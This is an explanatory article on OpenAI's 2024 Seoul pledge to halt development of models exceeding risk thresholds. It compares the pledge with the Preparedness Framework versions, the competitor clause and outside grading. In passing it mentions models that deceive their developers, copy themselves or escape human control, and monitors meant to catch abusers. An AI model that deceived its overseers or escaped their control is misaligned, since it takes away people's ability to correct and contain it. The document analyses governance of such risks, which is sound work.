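# OpenAI's 2024 Seoul pledge to halt development if a model's risks exceed its thresholds

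## May 2024 to February 2025: what OpenAI promised in Seoul and the policy it already had

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit. In Commitment IV, which goes furthest, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot bring its risks below limits they set in advance. OpenAI already had its own rules on when to stop, in the Preparedness Framework it had published five months earlier.

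The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, which followed a first meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories listed in the UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, include Google, Meta, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. No statute backs the promises, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Award winner, welcomed the promises in the same press release but added that a voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

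### The wording of Commitment IV

In the plain-text copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups its eight commitments under three headings: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it met the commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the rules in such frameworks "if-then commitments", because the developer names in advance the step it will take if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability.

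The pledge to halt depends on a threshold, which each company sets for itself under Commitment II. It is the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations that would cross it. It should also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them can veto its choice. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations and the European Union agreed on 22 May 2024 to work out shared thresholds, with proposals due before the Paris summit. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was still urging governments to produce some. In the meantime, Commitment IV relied on the companies' own thresholds.

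Commitment IV calls for "explicit processes" for a model whose risks meet or exceed a threshold, including processes to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it). The company makes this assessment itself. Under Commitment I it should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and under Commitment VIII it must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". Under Commitment VII it must be open about all this, except where openness would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. OpenAI therefore judges its own compliance, and the public sees the part of the evidence that OpenAI releases.

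So far the signatories have promised to have a procedure. They also promise that, "in the extreme", if mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring a model's risks under the thresholds, they will not develop or deploy it "at all". "In the extreme" is better read as a label for this case than as a further test, such as an emergency worse than a crossed threshold, because the text contains no such test.

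The phrase "cannot be applied" is harder to interpret. Bengio took the signatories to be promising to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". On his reading, the promise is a pause that lasts until adequate safeguards are ready. But if a model crossed a threshold in March and the company expected adequate safeguards in September, someone could argue that mitigations can be applied, only later, and that training may continue in the meantime. That reading would limit the promise to models that no safeguard could ever make safe, and nobody could establish that a model was one of them. It also fits poorly with the preceding clause, which lets development continue only while residual risk stays below the threshold.

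The promise also covers developing a model, which means training and improving it, as well as deploying it, or putting it into use. A model on a company's own servers can do harm if someone steals it. METR gives this as a reason to stop training, since the model may become more capable before its weights are adequately secured. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary of Britain, one of the hosts, left out development when she summed up the companies' task on 22 May as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". It was easier for a company to hold back a model than to stop developing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which quotes the full wording, calls the promise "a strong pre-commitment".

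### The preamble and the footnote

Two other passages weaken the promise. In the preamble, the signatories say that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve in the future", in which case they will publish the change and their reasons. OpenAI could therefore move its thresholds, or rewrite what happens when a model crosses them, and still comply as long as it explained the change publicly. A company that abolished every condition for stopping could hardly call the result a new approach to managing risk, but the text names nobody to decide when a change amounts to withdrawal. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised this flexibility on the day, saying the company was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches as the science moves.

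A footnote allows thresholds to be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm, from a capability threshold, which is a limit on what a model can do. Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In 2024, AI companies had capability thresholds but no such figures. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level, but advised companies to rely mainly on them because estimates of AI risk are so poor.

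This leaves part of Commitment IV to the company's judgement. A model trained to refuse requests for malware may still be able to write it, so a capability threshold, once crossed, generally stays crossed, and the company must decide by some other means whether its safeguards have brought the *risk* back down. "Other relevant risk factors" is even broader and could include whether a rival has already released something comparable, a consideration that OpenAI added to its policy in 2025. The footnote ends with a stricter requirement, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

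### The Preparedness Framework before Seoul

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It tracks four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. In each category, a model scores low, medium, high or critical. The cybersecurity scale, shortened here, shows roughly how far apart these levels are.

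| Level | What the model can do | If it scores this with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers with little beyond translation and similar chores | OpenAI may deploy it and develop it further |
| Medium | Makes operators much faster at key attack tasks, for example twice as fast | OpenAI may deploy it and develop it further |
| High | Unaided, finds and demonstrates valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | OpenAI may develop it further but not deploy it |
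| Critical | Unaided, builds working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a bare goal | OpenAI may do neither |

OpenAI was to score every model twice, before and after mitigation. For the first score, testers would use the most dangerous version they knew how to make, including copies fine-tuned for the misuse in question with no safeguards. For the second, they would run the same tests with the safeguards on. They would repeat both sets of tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. A high score in one category was enough to trigger the rules. Both limits depended on the score after mitigation, which was the Beta's version of residual risk.

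Critics doubted the framework's risk levels more than its structure. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first praised the document but withdrew most of the praise a day later, arguing that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category". OpenAI itself called its levels speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* criticised loose terms such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable people will interpret differently and a company with money at stake could read in its own favour. It still judged the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic considerably better than nothing, since a company gives something up by promising to stop. The objection about levels applies equally to the Seoul pledge, because Commitment IV has no effect until a model reaches a threshold.

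The Beta commits OpenAI to "ensuring there are sufficient mitigations in place" by the time a model reaches the critical level, so that its score after mitigation is at most high. OpenAI may still do work that makes the model safer, and it may keep making the model more capable if it can "reasonably assure" itself that this is safe. Unlike the Seoul text, the Beta also requires OpenAI to have dependable evidence that a model with critical abilities will not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions.

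Under OpenAI's policy, a Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the leadership appoints, weighs the evidence and recommends measures. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board of directors receives the papers and can reverse the decision. OpenAI told the group to prefer targeted measures that disrupt as little as possible and described a pause in development or deployment as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

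### A model that scores critical

The Beta includes a hypothetical case in which the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. The team's revised projections show a model reaching critical risk for cybersecurity within six months, once training finishes. The team requests an urgent review, and the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept its evidence. OpenAI must then "not continue with the training and development of that model" until safeguards will keep the risk at high or below, and must protect the weights against anyone with a new motive to steal them. The group draws up measures, the chief executive approves them, and the board lets the decision stand. Further tests place the model at high risk with its safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

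Read literally, this scenario is stricter than the rule it illustrates. In the scenario, training stops because of a forecast, while the rule only requires safeguards to be ready when the model reaches the critical level. The end of the scenario suggests that OpenAI may have meant to stop only the part of training that would bring the model to that level.

In this favorable case, OpenAI can keep improving the model but cannot release it until the score falls another step, to medium. The Beta counts restricting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so a model with critical abilities could in principle reach selected customers.

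OpenAI did not describe what would happen if a model still tested as critical with every available safeguard on, but its rules determine most of it. The company would have to stop developing the model's capabilities, could not release it, and would turn its efforts to the safety problem. It could keep the weights, whereas Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which METR quotes beside OpenAI's, provides for deleting them if neither the required security nor an adequate stopgap is possible. It is less clear whether staff could keep using the model. OpenAI defined deployment as "releasing a technology for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology, and an engineer who asks the finished model to debug an unrelated program is doing neither. The forum post of December 2023 pointed out this omission. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post from May 2024,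 pointed out the same omission in the Seoul text, and its author thought that much of the risk might come from companies using their own models to build the next ones.

### What OpenAI said about the pledge

On the day of the signing, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update that described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and named the Preparedness Framework as an example of what companies had now pledged to publish. The update repeats the framework's rule that OpenAI won't release a new model above medium risk until safeguards bring it back to medium. It omits both the framework's limit on development and the promise made that day not to develop a model at all if its risks exceed the thresholds. As in the Beta, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership makes the final decisions, and the board provides oversight.

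OpenAI repeated both limits in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it prepared for the Paris summit in February 2025. It wrote that it could "currently" deploy only models at medium or below after mitigation, and could continue to develop only those at high or below. The same document announced a revised framework for later that year, with "refinements to our risk thresholds". OpenAI gave its reasons for the revision in general terms (testing, expert feedback, new research), much as the Seoul preamble asks. It also described a new board committee on safety and security with authority to delay a release, but mentioned no such authority over training.

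By then OpenAI had long since published a framework, as the commitments required. Eight of the twenty signatories had still not done so in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Beta closely matched Commitment IV and was stricter in some respects, since it applied to forecasts as well as results and set a separate, lower limit for release. It was less strict in allowing safety work on a model that Commitment IV would bar a company from developing "at all", though it would make little sense for a halt to forbid repairs.

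Commitment IV has one kind of threshold for both development and deployment, while the Beta had a separate one for each. OpenAI never said which of the Beta's risk levels counted as intolerable under the pledge. If a model was intolerable once it scored high with its safeguards on, the Beta contradicted the pledge from the first day by allowing OpenAI to continue training it. If only critical was intolerable, the Beta complied, and its ban on releasing high-scoring models went further than the pledge required. The more natural reading is that each activity has its own threshold, since a model that is too dangerous to sell may be safe enough in a well-guarded building. On that reading, a company that followed the Beta would also have kept Commitment IV. The question did not arise in OpenAI's published results. For example, o1-preview, one of its 2024 models, scored medium for biological threats,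 two levels below the point where training would have had to stop.

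## April 2025: the new halt rule and the clause on competitors

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Beta with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It kept a rule to halt development of its most dangerous models but dropped the Beta's fixed limits on risk. It also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor takes less care.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Beta used the same dollar figure but didn't specify a number of people. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those available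 in 2021. Three categories meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
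| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Unaided, finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits for them, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a bare goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, by 2024 standards | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

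The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is lower than in the Beta, where the first route to it required exploits for all software. A model that could break into dozens of power grids and banks but failed on one obscure program would not have qualified that way. OpenAI left this change out of its change log, and its description of the associated risk still refers to "all software". Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new threshold still sounded extremely high. The change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* justified the company's first Critical rating by the model's ability to exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems".

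The halt rule no longer covered some other dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, into "research categories", which it studies but for which it sets no High or Critical level. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of its risks need a response from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

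In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake. An AI safety researcher who spoke to them anonymously found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules. It includes risk tiers for a related subject, "harmful manipulation". When OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

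### The halt rule

At each of the three Critical levels, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Elsewhere, the same document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Together, these passages mean that OpenAI must stop until it knows what safeguards would be enough, and may resume only with those safeguards working. On its own, the word "specified" would let OpenAI resume training after writing down what safeguards it needs but before building them. Only the combined reading fits Commitment IV, because a written plan does not reduce residual risk.

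In April 2025 OpenAI had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only High, and Stein-Perlman concluded that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it did. Until then the halt rule was stricter than it looks, because development of any model that reached Critical would have had to stop. The update was late, as OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after it had determined that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.

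As written, the new rule is also stricter than the Beta because it has no exceptions for safety work or for improvements that OpenAI considers safe. But Version 2 doesn't define "development", so OpenAI would have to decide whether a halt covers, for example, training a model to refuse more requests.

A halt also depends on someone noticing that a model has reached the threshold. Unlike the Beta, Version 2 sets no fixed testing interval. OpenAI tests models before deployment, and tests a checkpoint during training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need extra safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt applies only when a model reaches the threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the Beta was better on forecasting.

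Late detection would matter most for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a generation of progress (such as from o1 to o3) in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations before this test required it to stop. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research scientist agent, but gives no method for recognising one.

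### From a score to a judgement

Version 2 drops the Beta's limits on a model's score after mitigation. Instead, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the ways harm could occur, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure whether it works. Against malicious users, for example, they might show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch abusers in time, or that only trusted people have access.

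OpenAI had a good reason for the change. It called the old method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agreed. A model trained to refuse will usually refuse a plain request for malware and so appear safe in the tests, even if a determined attacker could quickly get around the refusal.

However, the new method sets no fixed limit on the remaining risk. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and that a standard of "sufficiently" minimising risk would fit any level of danger. This is a problem under Commitment IV, which calls for a company to keep residual risk below thresholds it has set beforehand. OpenAI set the Beta's limits before testing any particular model. Version 2 also sets its capability thresholds in advance, but when the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model, it judges how much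 risk may remain.

Under both policies, OpenAI could release a model with high capabilities if its safeguards were good enough, but version 2 changed how OpenAI decides whether they are. The Beta's limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, while High in version 2 describes the model's capabilities before safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported a simpler loosening, in which OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards after previously refusing to release anything above "medium risk". Their comparison treats the two ratings as if they measured the same thing.

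As under the Beta, the chief executive or a designee makes that decision, with or without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. The decision includes "accepting any residual risks". Leadership also approves changes to the framework, so the person who would have to order a halt can change the rule that requires one. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, and doubted that the advisory group or the board would successfully object.

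OpenAI now commits to having third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. In the Beta, it had promised independent audits of its scores. Stein-Perlman, who says that OpenAI ignored that promise, called the new wording "weaker but more honest". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained about the omission of the general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models, but said on X that he was happy overall to see an update.

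### The competitor clause

Section 4.3 of version 2, "Marginal risk", applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same capability area. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support its claim that they are.

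OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that introduced the policy, describes the trigger as a rival's release of a dangerous model. The policy itself also covers a model that a rival has developed but not released. OpenAI would find it hard to use the clause in that case, because it would have to confirm the abilities of a model it cannot try and show that loosening its own safeguards adds little risk when the public has no access to the rival's model.

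The clause applies to Critical as well as High, so it also affects the halt rule. A halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If the clause lets OpenAI lower that standard, OpenAI can resume development sooner, though it does not give itself permission to skip a halt.

OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, points out that companies may also worry that strict safeguards put them at a disadvantage, although none gives this reason in its policy. The paper found that six companies' policies make at least some reference to competitors' models. Anthropic adopted a broad clause on competitors six months before OpenAI did. Its 2023 policy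 had allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic promises to press the American government for regulation if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI doesn't promise this, but it does commit to staying safer than the rival.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom and that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was criticizing the race to build smarter-than-human AI in general and did not discuss the clause's conditions.

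Stein-Perlman, otherwise one of the harsher critics, liked the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he preferred a company that promises to announce weaker safeguards to one that doesn't. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. His approval depends on his doubt that the policy would constrain OpenAI in any case. Someone who expected OpenAI to keep the stricter rule would see the clause as a loss.

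### Would using the clause break the Seoul pledge?

An example with invented numbers shows where the clause and Commitment IV differ. Suppose OpenAI decides in advance to tolerate at most a 1% chance per year that someone uses one of its models to carry out a severe cyberattack. A rival is already selling a model with few safeguards, which carries a 5% chance. OpenAI then finishes an equally capable model, and the best safeguards it can build bring the chance down to 3%. Some people who would misuse OpenAI's model would otherwise have done the same damage with the rival's, so the total risk rises by less than three percentage points. The table ignores this overlap and simply adds the risks.

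| Share of the risk from OpenAI's model that would exist anyway because of the rival's | Risk that OpenAI's model adds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15 points | 5.15% |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 6.5% |
| None | 3 points | 8% |

In the first row, OpenAI could reasonably say that its model does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its model is also safer than the rival's. The clause would allow a release if OpenAI announced the adjustment and shared its evidence. In the last row, the total rises by more than half, so the clause would not allow a release.

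Williams and colleagues explain why the case in the first row may be rare. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may use the best-known product, which is a particular concern for OpenAI because it makes ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have to know how capable and well protected the rival's model is, and companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed one of its thresholds.

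The last row is more realistic when the danger is a model that escapes human control. If a rival's model escapes, OpenAI's could still escape too. Williams and colleagues note that if one such model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double that risk. OpenAI's reasoning is therefore weakest for AI self-improvement, where it cites a threat to human control, but the clause treats that category the same as the others.

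Small additions also accumulate. If ten companies each released a model that added 0.15 percentage points, the total in the example would rise from 5% to 6.5%, though each company could call its own share negligible. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

The result under Commitment IV is the same in all three rows. The commitment concerns the risks that a company's own "model or system poses", and AGORA's copy of the text has no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI's model poses a 3% risk against a threshold of 1%, and no available safeguard lowers that risk, so OpenAI should not deploy the model or develop it further. An exception for rivals' conduct would defeat much of the purpose of a joint promise, since one careless company could release all the others from it.

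OpenAI could reply that a halt in the first row would set it back a great deal and make the world only slightly safer. It could also point to the Seoul text, which lets companies define thresholds by "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors". A rival's model on open sale is arguably both. If OpenAI had set its limit at one percentage point of *added* risk, the case in the first row would comply. The preamble also lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and OpenAI published the clause with its reasons.

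The stricter reading is better because OpenAI did not define its thresholds relative to what rivals have released. It judges whether a risk is "net new" by comparison with older tools, giving 2021 as an example, and it also uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for High in biology and chemistry. A rival's later release does not change that baseline. The clause changes what OpenAI must do once a model reaches High or Critical, but not the thresholds themselves. The preamble may permit OpenAI to make that change, but OpenAI would then have amended its promise, and a release in the first row would not keep the promise as signed.

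OpenAI's best counter-argument comes from a less noticed passage in section 4.2, which says the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This includes rivals' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. On this view, the amount of risk OpenAI tolerates has depended on its competitors all along. But then outsiders could hardly tell where the threshold lies, and the Seoul footnote says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached it.

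OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the competitor clause. When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it wrote that the rating required stronger safeguards. Its silence about the clause is weak evidence that rivals have not influenced its decisions, because section 4.2 lets the Safety Advisory Group consider their models without confirming anything rigorously or telling the public.

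## 2025 to mid-2026: how outside assessors graded OpenAI's policy

Between February 2025 and July 2026, three organisations graded the safety policies of OpenAI and its rivals, and none gave OpenAI's high marks. They mostly assessed the policy's wording, which is easier to check than OpenAI's conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, a violation that can lead to a fine under a new Californian law.

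### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the signatories' safety frameworks were due. The tracker gives the sixteen original signatories letter grades based on whether they adopted the policy they had promised and on its quality. In its announcement, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, so OpenAI's was no higher.

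The announcement names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten, but not OpenAI. It credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The main criticism, which applied to every company, was that their risk thresholds were vague and did not cover enough.

OpenAI's February grade was for the Beta, which OpenAI had cited that month as progress on its Seoul commitments. Version 2 replaced the Beta in April, so the grade does not cover Version 2's halt rule or competitor clause.

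### Two scored assessments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept and to pair each danger sign with a measurable standard for safeguards. For example, if a model can write a certain kind of exploit, its safeguards might have to stop 99% of attempts to obtain one. Under their criteria, a company that can't meet the standard should pause development or deployment until it can, which is close to what Commitment IV asks for.

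The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, with OpenAI in between. The researchers calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that the low scores were not only a result of criteria nobody had yet worked out how to meet.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge their commitments to halt with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Version 2 is better on both points. Under it, OpenAI must halt at Critical, and the chief executive makes the decision, subject to reversal by the board. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Both criticisms fit OpenAI well. For Critical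 models, it promised to develop safeguards but did not specify them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Max Tegmark, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert could decide how to weigh the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant to the Seoul pledge than the overall grade, which also covers matters such as watermarking and user privacy.

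| Assessment | OpenAI policy in force | OpenAI's result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Beta | B- or lower | B- (Anthropic) |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Version 2 | 34% or lower | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Version 2 | C+ overall | C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Version 2 | C overall, C+ for safety frameworks | C+ overall, B- for safety frameworks (Anthropic) |

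OpenAI's fall from C+ to C overall means little for the pledge. Its summer score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute lists the grade as a C+ at one point in its commentary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the same in both editions, so a change in its text can't explain the fall.

The two assessments of version 2 only partly corroborate each other, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence, although the institute's panel did its own grading. Both groups acknowledge that they depend on what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect practice, and a company could score well on their criteria while ignoring its policy. The institute looks at some conduct, such as the tests a company has run, but has to assume that official reports are truthful.

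OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which bears on the part of the pledge about development. The institute credited OpenAI for disclosing this, which no other company had done, but advised it to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. It also recommended that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

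### A retreat from promises to pause

The summer index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. One reviewer judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by replacing its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The reviewers identified the competitor clause as OpenAI's retreat. It is fair to say that the clause weakened OpenAI's pledge, but it did not void the pledge, since the halt rule still stands.

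The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first. The Seoul pledge to halt development, in Commitment IV, does not depend on other companies stopping too.

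### What version 2 guarantees

In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues gave a harsher academic verdict in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They borrowed a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour, which distinguishes, for instance, a speed bump that discourages fast driving from a locked gate that prevents entry. They classified each passage of version 2 by whether it demands, requests, encourages or only allows an action.

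Coggins and colleagues found that the framework requires nothing of OpenAI. It requests systematic testing in only three areas and does not prioritize 21 of the 24 types of risk in a standard catalogue for evaluation. By dropping the Beta's "low" and "medium" labels, it encourages OpenAI to release models that would once have scored medium. It also allows the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and release more dangerous models. Coggins and colleagues doubted that the board would be an effective check, since its public attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 had failed.

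The point about the chief executive is well founded, but the overall conclusion follows partly from the method. The researchers count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could pass that test, however strict its wording. They don't discuss the halt rule, the framework's most demanding instruction. Their argument would still apply to it, because the person who can overrule the advisers on safeguards also decides whether to halt. A law that makes companies follow their published policies could change that, and California's came into force four months later.

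### Would the self-improvement threshold trigger too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the test under which a model reaches Critical if AI progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months. The post argued that OpenAI would have made about three years' worth of progress by the time it noticed that the threshold had been crossed.

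That figure depends on what "several months" means. At five times the normal speed, three months bring 15 months of progress. Three years of progress would take 7.2 months (36 ÷ 5), which is a generous reading of "several". But progress would probably not speed up fivefold overnight. If it accelerated steadily from normal speed to fivefold over a year, it would average three times normal, and OpenAI would make three years of progress before the several months began. So the estimate is plausible, though not for the reason the post gives. The post notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up as its threshold, and at that pace three months bring only six months of progress.

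The policy's other test, a superhuman research scientist agent, could trigger the halt earlier. But the post also criticizes the policy for letting OpenAI alone decide whether a model has reached the threshold. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 without an outside evaluation of the model. The policy also doesn't define a generation of progress, so honest observers could disagree about whether the speed-up had happened.

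The post proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body judges that a model can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a human expert two months. METR already publishes estimates of this kind. Outsiders could check such a rule far more easily than OpenAI's, but it would still be hard to apply, because someone has to find tasks that long and establish how long they take people.

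### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but was applying the safeguards for that level anyway.

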